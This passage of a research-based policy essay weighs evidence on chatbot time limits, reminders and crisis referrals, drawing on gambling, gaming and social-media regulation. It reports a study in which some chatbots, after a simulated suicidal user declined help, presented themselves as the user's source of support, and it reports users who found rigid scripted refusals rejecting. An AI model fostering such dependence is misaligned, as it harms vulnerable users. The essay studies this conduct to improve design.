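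A smaller trial of a companion app also found little effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week experiment in which people either chatted with Replika or played word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the experiment found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships among its 183 participants. A month later, the word games had been more habit-forming than Replika.

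Averages like these can hide serious harm to a few people. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people with and without suicidal thoughts in the past year reported similar benefits from chatbots, but those with suicidal thoughts reported more reliance and more harmful experiences. Minutes of use may also be the wrong measure. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* defines dependence partly by what becomes less important to the user than the chatbot. By that standard, a teenager who talks to a companion for an hour and still sees his friends may be less dependent than one who talks for half an hour and has stopped seeing them.

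### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Some states have chosen a simpler product change, requiring companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University doubt that this will help. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their February 2026 opinion paper.

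Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that people who seek out a companion chatbot generally know it isn't human and become attached to it anyway. Some confide in it because it isn't human and so can't judge them or gossip about them. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder that the chatbot isn't human could strengthen the bond it was meant to weaken. A person who feels that only the chatbot supports her may also feel lonelier after the reminder, and the researchers warn that in extreme cases this could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

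Other research supports parts of this argument. Data & Society's interviewees knew they were talking to a chatbot. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) also found that these conversations mattered emotionally to people who knew they were artificial. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, one user felt sad about venting to an AI because there seemed to be no one else. But none of this shows how reminders affect the people who receive them. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo did not run an experiment, and they call for research on when to send reminders and when not to.

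Their argument also applies less well to a young child, or to someone with psychosis who believes the chatbot is conscious, because they may not already know what the reminder tells them. For other users, the timing may matter most. Oduro thinks the usual notices do little, but wants regular reminders of a chatbot's limitations and risks, including during emotional exchanges. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder is most likely to hurt during those exchanges. An operator could test this by randomly varying when users see the reminder and asking them later how they felt.

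There is little evidence about other prompts inside chatbots. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a browser tool that warned participants about risks for about a week while they used ChatGPT or Claude. The study does not establish that the warnings changed anyone's behaviour. It also notes that people pay less attention to security warnings as they see more of them. A break reminder could lose its effect in the same way, especially for someone like Ruth, who is up late every night.

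### What happens after a hotline referral

Companies have already built almost all chatbots to recommend outside help when a user discloses suicidal thoughts. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts in each conversation, and every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply.

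The simulated user then refused up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always kept recommending it through all ten. In all five available comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner. Chatbots that stopped sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could encourage the dependence that safer design is supposed to prevent.

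Repeating the referral isn't clearly better. After the conversation moved to another subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked whether the user was safe. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 173 asked what was stopping the user. Nepal and colleagues say nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Their simulated user refused in the same words every time, but a real person might explain why or change her mind.

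Some users experience a scripted referral as a rejection. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) uses the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the distress that can follow when a chatbot that seemed to be listening switches to a disclaimer and a hotline number. Users have called such refusals "arbitrary" and described having to "fight with AI to get empathy". These accounts don't show how common the experience is or whether it increases anyone's risk. They are consistent with the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, in which 81% of respondents had received generic or repetitive replies and those who received more of them reported worse outcomes.

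People generally don't object to referrals as such. In the same survey, 98% of those who had received a suggestion to seek professional or crisis support thought chatbots should make such suggestions. Participants also ranked six replies to someone having suicidal thoughts, and they preferred a reply that acknowledged the person before showing crisis resources to one that showed the resources immediately. They were divided about connecting the person to a human at once, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. Clinicians would most want a handover for the people at highest risk, but this group had the weakest preference for crisis resources or a handover, so they would be the least likely to welcome a forced one.

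Referrals were popular but had no detectable link with whether people contacted a professional. Suggestions to talk to a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting someone the person trusted. This doesn't prove that the suggestions caused the contact, because a chatbot may be more likely to mention friends to people who have talked about having them. But the idea is promising and inexpensive to test.

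Many users will need more than the suggestion. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected accounts from 53 people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. They often did so because they couldn't reach a professional or feared burdening other people. A referral sends such a person back to the options she was avoiding. Ajmani and colleagues think a chatbot should instead make her readier to take a positive step while calming any intention to do harm. If Ruth declined the crisis line, the chatbot could ask what happened the last time she called, then offer to help her write a short message to her sister. That would still be an offer, but it would respond to what she had said.

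### The crises that better design would miss

Critics reply that even a well-designed chatbot will sometimes talk to someone in danger. Ruth's despair may come from her job or her illness rather than the software. Even if the chatbot had been honest all evening and had let her say goodnight, she might still have come back at two and written that life is not worth living.

Safer design will also fail sometimes, although chatbots have improved. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes an older test of five companion apps in which more than half of the replies to crisis messages were unhelpful or risky. The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested did far better on the first reply. But Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that in October 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline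 or a professional. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 107 people said that staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was a very important reason for using AI, and only 61% of them said it usually helped.

Users can also avoid a safer product. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that teenagers may prefer chatbots with fewer safeguards. That is a reason to require safeguards from every company, but also a reason to expect that some dangerous conversations will continue.

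Oduro's version of the safer-design position, the most developed one, accepts much of this. Oduro wants chatbots to recognise signs of crisis, become less engaging in response, and pass users on to human support or a crisis line. Oduro would also require chatbots to become less engaging after a certain amount of time. A user who could not switch this off would face a mild imposed limit, so the position does not entirely avoid interruption. Oduro also asks for clear transitions to human support but does not specify whether a user may decline them, so operators would have no rule to follow if Ruth refused to be passed on.

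## What gambling shows about voluntary and compulsory limits

Online gambling offers the longest record of how people respond when a company suggests that they stop and when it makes them stop. A gambling site can track every bet, much as a chatbot operator has every message. Some customers of both find it hard to stop, and psychologists describe long gambling sessions as inducing a trance-like state in which people lose track of time.

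A gambling company also profits from customers who are losing control. Lotteritilsynet, Norway's gambling regulator, gives an example in *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026). In every month of 2025, fewer than 1% of active customers at Norsk Rikstoto, the country's horse-betting monopoly, were at high risk of gambling problems. In five of those months, these customers supplied more than 15% of the company's revenue.

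The comparison is weaker for harm. A gambling site can count a customer's losses exactly, and a regulator can cap them. Nobody can calculate what Ruth has lost by talking to a chatbot until two in the morning, and she may have gained something.

### Limits that customers can choose

Gambling sites commonly let customers set a deposit limit, which caps what they pay into an account over a day, week or month, or a loss limit, which caps what they lose. Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-setting in online gambling*, compared online gambling law in 30 European countries and found that 27 had rules on limits. In most of these countries, setting a limit is optional for customers. Marionneau and colleagues report that uptake of voluntary limits ranged from about 1% to 90% across studies.

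Uptake is weak evidence of whether limits work, because gamblers who set them differ from those who don't. Someone who searches a gambling website for a way to restrict herself may already know she has a problem. In a fair test, something other than gamblers' own motivation has to affect who sets a limit.

Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, report such a test at Paf, a publicly governed gambling company based in Finland's Åland Islands. Paf randomly assigned new customers to four groups. One saw a prompt to set a weekly deposit limit while registering, another just before the first deposit and a third just after it. The fourth saw no prompt but could find the tool in a menu. Customers could choose any amount or decline. Those who set a limit could lower it immediately, but increases and removals took effect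 only after seven days.

The researchers followed 4,328 customers who mainly played online slot games for 90 days. The prompts greatly increased the number of people with limits, but had no detectable effect on losses:

| When the prompt appeared | Customers who set a limit | Customers who lost money overall |
|---|---|---|
| During registration | 45.0% | 79.1% |
| Before the first deposit | 38.8% | 80.5% |
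| After the first deposit | 21.9% | 77.5% |
| Never | 6.5% | 79.2% |

Among those who lost money, customers who were prompted lost about as much as those who were not. The result was the same for the 10% of customers who gambled on the most days, so it is not due only to the many people who tried the site once and left.

Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the customers who most needed a limit declined it, set it too high, or later raised or removed it. In each group, between 29% and 41% of those who set a limit raised or removed it during the 90 days. The trial tested only the prompt to set a limit, so it can't show what would happen if everyone had to keep a sensible one. It also could not detect gambling on other sites. A grant from Paf funded Ivanova's doctoral position, and the research council of Svenska Spel, a Swedish state-owned operator, funded Magnusson's. The result did not make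 either company's product look good, and the researchers warned against marketing limit-setting tools as protection.

Voluntary limits worked better in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues than they did at Paf. Participants in the experiment had help choosing their limits, while Paf's customers had come to gamble and saw one question.

Britain's newest rules nevertheless rely on a prompt. Since 31 October 2025, licensed operators have had to ask customers to set a financial limit before their first deposit, according to Focus Gaming News' *New Gambling Commission measures on player deposits to come in to force*. This requirement closely resembles the version of Paf's prompt that led 39% of customers to set a limit but did not reduce their losses.

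A second set of British rules defines deposit limits. The regulator, the Gambling Commission, moved the start date from 30 June to 30 September 2026 to give operators more time for technical work (*Implementation extension for new deposit limit requirements*, 2026). Operators must now offer a "gross" limit, which counts everything a customer pays in. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Deposit limits redefined* explains that operators must block further deposits once she reaches it. If she sets a gross limit of £100, deposits £100 and withdraws £60, she can't deposit again until the period ends. A "net" limit would let her put the £60 back.

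Under these rules, the company must offer a limit, which applies only if the customer sets one. Britain does impose some restrictions on everyone, such as a maximum stake of £5 on online slots, or £2 for customers under 25. Restricting people's total spending has been harder. In May 2026 the Gambling Commission had still not decided whether or when to introduce financial risk assessments for customers, according to SBC News' *Commission pushes back deposit limit deadline in midst of UK affordability debate* (2026).

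### Norway's compulsory loss limits

Norway caps how much each customer of its two gambling monopolies can lose. Norsk Tipping runs lotteries, sports betting and online casino games, while Norsk Rikstoto takes bets on horses. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* explains that Norsk Tipping's customers must use a registered account for everything except paper scratch cards. The company can therefore apply a cap to each person across all these games and any device.

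The cap is 20,000 kroner (about €1,700) a month at each monopoly, but Norsk Tipping limits customers aged 18 to 20 to 2,000 kroner a month. Online casino games have their own caps of 4,000 kroner a day and 7,500 a month, and customers may choose lower limits for themselves. Someone who reaches a cap has to wait until the next day or month to continue.

Lotteritilsynet reports that the average loss per customer fell at both monopolies in 2025. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that existing customers gambled less. Norsk Tipping's online casino gained almost 50,000 customers in a year, and if many of them bet small amounts, that alone would lower the average. Total customer losses on the group of instant games that includes the casino rose by 11%.

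Lotteritilsynet's *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2024) notes that a national survey found a marked fall in gambling problems since the previous one. The caps may have contributed, but Norway was also stopping banks from processing payments to unlicensed sites and restricting gambling advertising. Norway applied the caps to everyone, so there is no comparison group to separate these effects.

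The 20,000-kroner cap also restrains relatively few people. Norsk Tipping's customers had set their own monthly limits at 3,300 kroner on average, and only about 5,100 people a month lost more than 10,000 kroner. Under the cap, a customer could still lose 240,000 kroner in a year, which would ruin many households. An older example shows how little a generous cap may do. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) examined two years of betting by 47,000 customers of bwin, which limited deposits. Only 160 (0.3%) ever exceeded the limit, and they gambled slightly more unfavourably afterwards.

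Compulsory limits also need maintenance, because optional settings and technical faults can weaken them. Norsk Rikstoto lets customers add their winnings from the past year to their loss limits, and 97% of its high-risk customers had turned this option on. A technical fault let 806 customers bet beyond their limits at various times between December 2022 and September 2025, and the regulator fined the company six million kroner for it.

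### Whether players moved to unlicensed sites

Gambling companies often argue that customers who reach a compulsory limit will move to an unlicensed site with no protections. Norway has tried several ways of measuring this displacement.

The most direct evidence comes from *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data*, in which Auer, Reiestad and Griffiths surveyed 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers after the company introduced its monthly cap. Four-fifths viewed the cap positively, and very few reported playing elsewhere after reaching their limits. But a survey of a company's customers tends to miss people who left because of the cap, and those who stayed might not admit to using an unlicensed site.

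Estimates of the whole market include the people who left, but they are less certain. The Norwegian regulator's *Norske pengespel 2024* (Lotteritilsynet, 2025) put foreign operators' revenue at 1.1 to 1.5 billion kroner in 2024, about 9% of the Norwegian market. The regulator's estimate for 2025 was 1.7 to 2.1 billion, or about 13%. It did not conclude that unlicensed gambling had grown, because it had lost some of its old data sources and had started using estimates of web traffic. The new method also captured teenagers who bet with items from video games. Meanwhile, the share of adults who said in the regulator's quarterly surveys that they had used a foreign site fell from 3.8% to 2.6%, though a separate half-yearly survey found almost no change.

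First-time calls to Norway's gambling helpline rose by 44% in 2025, to 562, and online casino games were the main or only problem in 422 of them. Of those, 273 concerned only foreign operators and 15 concerned only Norsk Tipping. So the caps may largely fail to reach the people in most trouble. It's unclear from the calls whether the caps drove these people to foreign sites or whether they already gambled there.

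Other Nordic countries have similar difficulties. Marionneau, Kristiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainties in measuring offshore gambling*, reviewed 32 reports and found that most relied on figures from one private company, H2 Gambling Capital. Reports funded by the gambling industry tended to give higher estimates of unlicensed gambling because of the methods they used, and high estimates support operators' case against strict rules.

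Enough gambling in Norway has moved to other sites to worry the regulator, but nobody has measured how much of that shift the caps caused. Measuring it would require tracking individual players' gambling on every other site after they reached a cap.

Germany has many licensed operators, and a shared system limits each person's deposits across all of them to €1,000 a month. Customers can't evade the limit by opening an account with another licensed operator, but they can still use unlicensed sites. Marionneau and colleagues found no other country in their review with a scheme that covered several licensed operators.

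### What players did after a forced break

Forced breaks are the closest gambling equivalent of a chatbot lockout. They are meant to interrupt the player's trance and give her time to think. *Breaks in Play* (Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues, 2015) tested whether they might instead make her want to continue. In the study, 141 university students played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes, then had either no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break. Those given a break spent it reading about Leonardo da Vinci.

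Students' craving to play rose with the length of the break. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 30 after a three-minute break and 39 after an eight-minute break, and was significantly lower among students who had no break. Irritation at the interruption explained much of the difference. However, the students risked no money of their own, and Blaszczynski and colleagues acknowledge that boredom might explain the result. After a second round of play, the groups no longer differed in how much they wanted to continue.

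Studies of real gamblers don't show that breaks make them bet more, but short breaks achieved very little. In *The effects of a mandatory play break on subsequent gambling*, Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths (2019) used records from 7,190 people who played on Norsk Tipping's gambling terminals, which stopped for 90 seconds after an hour of continuous play. The researchers matched these sessions with similar ones that had no forced break, and found no significant difference in how long people played next time or how much they staked.

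Norsk Tipping then tried longer breaks in a randomised experiment on its website. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2021) reports on 21,129 customers who had at least one break over five weeks in April and May 2020. After an hour of continuous play, the site stopped them for 90 seconds, five minutes or 15 minutes, depending on their group. The table shows how long they waited before betting again, and how their stakes in the next hour of play compared with the hour before the break. It covers only the groups that could log out from the break screen and saw no summary of their spending.

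| Forced break | Half had bet again within | A quarter waited at least | Median change in stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0.6 minutes | 3 minutes | −19% |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 9 minutes | −19% |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 40 minutes | −17% |

In half of the cases, players were betting again less than seven minutes after a 15-minute break ended. Stakes fell by a similar amount whatever the length of the break, which suggests that the breaks did not cause the fall. The site interrupted people during unusually long sessions, and the session after an extreme one tends to be more ordinary anyway.

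Adding a log-out button to the break screen lengthened the wait by about 24%, but telling players how much they had bet, won and lost that day had no clear effect.

A follow-up analysis, *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023), found that longer breaks also led more people to stop for the day. Most of the effect disappeared when the 90-second break returned. Among people who usually resumed quickly, only those who had received more than nine of the 15-minute breaks still waited longer, by 66%. Before the experiment, quick resumers typically waited about ten seconds, so the increase could be as little as seven seconds.

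A much longer break produced the strongest immediate result. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) studied 2,021 British customers of the online casino company SkillOnNet. From August 2021, the company locked customers out for 60 minutes after their tenth deposit in a day. Before the change, customers who made ten deposits almost always bet again that day. Afterwards, they stopped betting for the day in 45% of cases, and the share who made no further deposits rose from 27% to 68%.

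These figures probably exaggerate the effect. The researchers compared the weeks before and after the change instead of randomly assigning customers. They also counted by calendar day, so anyone who made a tenth deposit after 11 p.m. had no chance to bet again that day. A player who resumed after midnight would count as having stopped. That might help explain why the share of people who bet the next day rose from 66% to 71% after the change. About three weeks later, customers who had been through a forced break were depositing and betting as much as similar customers had before the company introduced the breaks.

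For most players, then, a break of up to 15 minutes delayed gambling but did little to reduce it. An hour's break probably reduced it for the rest of the day, but there is no good evidence that a break of either length reduced it for weeks. Auer and Hopfgartner worked for neccton, an Austrian company that sells player-protection software to gambling operators, and the operators supplied the data. This gave them a commercial interest in finding that such tools work, though many of their results were disappointing.

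### When someone talks to the player

Since 2015, the Norwegian gambling company Norsk Tipping has contacted customers who spend heavily to talk about their gambling and help them change it if they want to. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* describes a randomised trial by Jonsson and colleagues that assigned 1,003 customers each to a phone call, a letter or no contact. The researchers measured "theoretical loss", an estimate of what a person's bets would lose on average, which removes the effect of luck. Over the next year, theoretical loss fell by 30% in the phone group, 13% in the letter group and 7% in the group that was not contacted. The final analysis included 596 people from each group.

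The call was an offered intervention, since customers could decline to talk or ignore the advice. It led more of them to lower their own loss limits. The automatic summaries did not work, perhaps because, unlike a person, they could not respond to what the customer said.

More recently, when high-risk customers did not respond to such approaches, Norsk Tipping made them complete an online exercise about their own spending before they could gamble again. Lotteritilsynet reports that some then changed or locked their limits, and it has asked the company to consider a similar exercise for young and new casino players. The exercise looks promising but is unproven, because Lotteritilsynet doesn't give a comparison group or say how many people changed their limits.

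### Bans that gamblers request

Self-exclusion lets a gambler ask a company, or a national register, to refuse her bets for a set time. She chooses the ban freely, but once it starts the operator has to turn her away even if she changes her mind. Britain's register, GAMSTOP, covers all licensed online operators. A customer can choose a ban of six months, one year or five years, and can't cancel it early.

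How a company presents the option to self-exclude makes a large difference to how many people use it. Lotteritilsynet told Norsk Tipping that its tools for pausing and self-exclusion were not good enough, and in November 2025 the company made them easier to see. Exclusions from all its games then rose by 200%, and those from its online casino by 350%. Few people have lifted their bans. This is a before-and-after comparison over a few months, but it suggests that many customers wanted a binding limit and had not found the tool for setting one. The tool also has to work. The regulator fined Norsk Tipping 36 million kroner because, for four months in 2024, people using its app on iPhones and iPads could not exclude themselves.

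In their review of unlicensed gambling, Marionneau and colleagues point out that people who exclude themselves from their country's legal gambling sites can still use foreign ones. The Norwegian figures show that few people lifted their bans, but not how many gambled elsewhere while banned.

### Applying the evidence to chatbots

An operator that asks every new user to set a time limit will probably persuade many to do so, but Paf's trial shows that this may not change how much they use the product. If a chatbot company announces that 40% of its users have limits, it should also publish how long they spend on the chatbot compared with a random group who were never asked. Norsk Tipping's exclusion button is also a reason to make stronger limits easy to find for people who already know they want one.

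The length of a compulsory break also matters. If Ruth were typing out of habit, a 90-second pause would probably only delay her. A 15-minute pause with a large button marked "Finish for tonight" might end the session for some people like her, but those who returned might not use the chatbot less the following week. The phone trial suggests that a company worried about a particular user might achieve more by having a trained person talk to her, although a call about money during the day is very different from a stranger joining a conversation about despair.

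Chatbot companies would find it much harder than Norway does to stop users from going elsewhere. Norwegian gamblers need a registered account, a state monopoly supplies most of the legal games, and the government can block payments to foreign sites. Ruth can use several chatbots for free, and no shared system tracks her total hours. A limit that applied across chatbots would require every company to identify her and report her use, a serious loss of privacy for someone discussing her mental health. But a user attached to one companion may not see another chatbot as a substitute, so we can't infer from gambling how many people would switch.

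The results are also harder to interpret for chatbots. A gambler who does not return after a break has at least stopped losing money on that site. If Ruth does not return, she may have fallen asleep or called her sister, or she may be in greater danger with nobody to talk to. An experiment on chatbot breaks would therefore have to ask people afterwards how they were and whom they had contacted, because minutes of use would fall even if a lockout had harmed them.

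Finally, the gambling breaks began after an hour of play or a tenth deposit, whatever the player had said, so customers had no reason to hide their feelings to avoid one. The pause in California's AB 1988 would begin because of what a user disclosed, and no gambling study tested anything like that. Gambling research therefore offers some guidance on breaks for people who stay up too late using chatbots, but very little on locking out someone who has just said she wants to die.

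## What time limits and bans did in games, social media and companion apps

Most of the gambling evidence concerns adults who are losing money. Governments and companies have aimed limits on games and social media mainly at children and teenagers, for whom lost sleep is a more likely harm than lost money. Some companion apps have gone beyond limits, withdrawing features or closing altogether while people were still attached to them.

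### A prompt after an hour and a pause before opening

TikTok sets a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18. The limit is offered rather than imposed, because a teenager who reaches it can continue by entering a passcode. KEYT, a California television station, describes this as an active decision to extend the session.

*States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reported that when TikTok tested its time-limit prompt, teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, a drop of 1.4%. The figures became public because of a faulty redaction. Fourteen attorneys general sued TikTok in October 2024 after investigating it for more than two years, and anyone could read the blacked-out passages in Kentucky's complaint by copying and pasting them.

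According to Kentucky, TikTok never aimed for much more. One of its measures of success was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and a project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that the state also alleged the company planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. TikTok replied that the complaint cherry-picked misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context. The quotations come from TikTok's opponent in a lawsuit, but TikTok ran the test itself and had little reason to understate the effect of a safety feature it was promoting.

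A few teenagers may have stopped at the hour while the rest typed in the passcode, and the average wouldn't show this. If Kentucky is right that the company didn't want people to use its product less, the test is a poor guide to what a better prompt could do.

The app one sec produced much larger effects with a pause of a few seconds. Users choose which apps they want to open less often. Each time someone tries to open one of these apps, one sec makes them wait, shows how often they have tried to open it recently, and asks whether they want to continue or turn back. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks. The users turned back 36% of the time, and by the end they were trying to open the chosen apps 37% less often than in the first week.

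That study had no control group, its participants already wanted to cut down, and Riedel developed the app. But the researchers also tested each part of the design in a randomised experiment, in which 500 people decided whether to watch social media clips. The option to turn back reduced viewing the most, the delay reduced it less, and a message encouraging people to reflect had no detectable effect.

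This fits the result at Norsk Tipping, where a log-out button on the break screen made gamblers wait longer before betting again. If an operator wants Ruth to consider going to bed, a short pause with a clear way to end the session will probably do more than a longer pause without one, and most of the benefit may come from the button, even though she can ignore it.

Both TikTok's prompt and one sec require a small effort before the user can continue. One sec interrupts before the first video, while TikTok's prompt comes after an hour of them. People also install one sec to restrain themselves, as the participants in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment did when they set their own limits, whereas TikTok's users didn't ask for its prompt. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, a randomised trial of a similar app called Wellspent, also found that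 people spent less time on the apps they considered most problematic, but it did not find that they felt more able to control their use. None of these studies gave the same prompt to volunteers and to people who had never asked for it, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from motivation.

### China's limits on children's playtime

China has tried the strictest compulsory time limits. From November 2019, online game companies had to limit players under 18 to an hour and a half a day, or three hours on public holidays, and block them between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays only.

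Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) tested the first set of rules in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, using records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The records covered about seven billion hours of play in China, from 11 weeks before the rules began to 11 weeks after. The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week.

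Heavy play did not fall. The share of player profiles with heavy play in a given week was 0.77% before the rules and 0.88% after, which made the odds 1.14 times as high. Zendle and colleagues had set 2.0 in advance as the smallest odds ratio that would matter in practice, and they did not conclude that the rules had backfired. Heavy play rose at least as much over the same months in countries with no such rules, including Belgium, Poland and Russia. Neither a separate analysis of 10,000 people who had played in every week of the period nor a check around the stricter rules of 2021 showed a reduction.

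The records did not include players' ages, a serious limitation for a study of a rule about children. Tencent, one of China's largest game companies, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playtime on its games in September 2020. If the share in the Unity data was similar, total playtime would have fallen by about 6% even if every child in China had stopped playing. A drop that small would be easy to miss, since average weekly play per account rose by about 7% after the rules began. Tencent's figure dates from ten months into the restrictions, so minors may have made up more of the total beforehand. Even so, a rule that applied to a small minority of players could hardly have moved the odds for all players as far as 2.0.

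The data also came mostly from small developers. Tencent said it complied with the rules, but tens of thousands of small companies may have lacked the means to check ages, and the government would have struggled to police them. Children shut out of Tencent's games could have moved to smaller ones, so the study covered much less of the market they would have left than of the market they were likely to join. Children could also borrow an adult's account, a known loophole.

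Zendle and colleagues think an ineffective policy is still the most plausible explanation. Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the rules did not visibly reduce heavy play across this part of the market. In November 2022, however, an industry body affiliated with China's games regulator reported that more than three-quarters of minors played for less than three hours a week, and declared that gaming addiction among them was basically solved. That body had an interest in announcing success, and company records don't identify children who play on a grandparent's account as children.

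### South Korea's midnight ban

From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred online game companies from serving anyone under 16 between midnight and early morning. The law is a close precedent for a midnight cut-off on chatbots, because it was meant to get teenagers to sleep.

The ban seems to have achieved very little. Zendle and colleagues cite a survey analysis suggesting that it did not reduce playtime, though they warn that people report their own playtime inaccurately. Lee, Kim and Hong (2017), in *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight*, compared teenagers the law covered with others it did not. They found almost no reduction in internet use and a gain of only a minute or two of sleep a night.

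The law's design helps explain this. It covered computer games but not most phone games, just as teenagers were moving to phones. Teenagers could also log in with a parent's identity number, or close the game at midnight and watch videos instead. When the government abandoned the ban, it kept a scheme that let families ask a company to block play at hours they chose.

### Australia's minimum age for accounts

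Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that don't can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. Children can still view some content without an account.

Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and more than 300,000 more by March. Meta alone removed 1,536,000 from Facebook and Instagram in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). These totals are weak evidence about children's lives, because one child may have had several accounts and may have opened another the next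 day.

The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, is running a two-year evaluation with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. The first report, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, and a parent of each, shortly before the law took effect and again about three months later.

| What the survey measured | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
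| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children using Pinterest, which eSafety did not list as restricted | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Children using Reddit, which it did | 6.1% | 9.4% |
| Children who agreed that most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who agreed that kids without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

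Social media use fell by less than account ownership. The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media* reports that use dropped by about five percentage points. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten children still used social media in some form.

The regulator had earlier published a much larger fall in account ownership, from 49.7% to 31.3%, which The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) presented as a sign of success. That figure may have come from an early eSafety survey, *Under the new age restrictions*, which questioned parents about six weeks after the restrictions began. If so, it deserves less weight than children's own reports, because many parents did not know what their children were doing.

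Most children who kept their accounts did not need clever tricks to do so. Half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly. About 37% had listed their age as 16 or over. Few had help from a parent or used a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location.

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, found much the same among 408 adolescents surveyed before the law and three months after. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Between 15% and 19% had used a fake account, and only 2% to 3% had used a VPN or a similar tool.

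Barnes and colleagues also tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over. The two groups should differ in little except whether the law covers them, so the law would probably be the cause of any sudden jump in use at the sixteenth birthday. They found no such jump, but their estimate for daily use came from only 87 teenagers near the threshold. The estimated difference was 5 percentage points, with a margin of error running from a fall of 92 points to a rise of 83. The comparison is therefore almost no evidence either way, though some news reports treated it as evidence that the ban had failed.

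The simpler figures from the same study are a little more encouraging. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. This 18-point difference is weak evidence of a real effect, because the samples were small and use in the two age groups might have diverged anyway. Daily use hardly changed among 12- and 13-year-olds.

Barnes and colleagues found no sign that children who lost Instagram turned to companion chatbots instead, as some people had feared. Depending on the age group, 23% to 40% of participants thought they were spending less time with AI companions since the law began, and 8% to 12% thought they were spending more. Messaging apps gained the most. But these are the teenagers' own impressions, and most of them had not lost access to social media.

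The change in parents' awareness matters more for chatbots. It appeared only among parents of girls and parents of children aged 10 to 12. Nobody has shown that the law caused it, but a child with an account she isn't supposed to have has a reason to hide it, even though she can't be punished. A girl who hides a chatbot in which she writes about wanting to die loses much more adult help than one who hides an Instagram account on which a stranger starts messaging her.

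eSafety found little change in children's wellbeing or in family conflict, and about two-thirds of the children said the restrictions had not affected them. That can't settle whether a minimum age improves mental health, since so many still had their accounts. In a commentary on the study by Barnes and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's ban, youth still use social media daily*, Amrit Kaur Purba wrote that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one".

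### When a companion changes or disappears

An Australian teenager who loses Instagram can still message the same friends, but losing a companion chatbot may end the relationship itself. Companies have imposed this loss on users several times, usually under pressure from regulators or lawsuits, and without any sign that the individual users were in danger.

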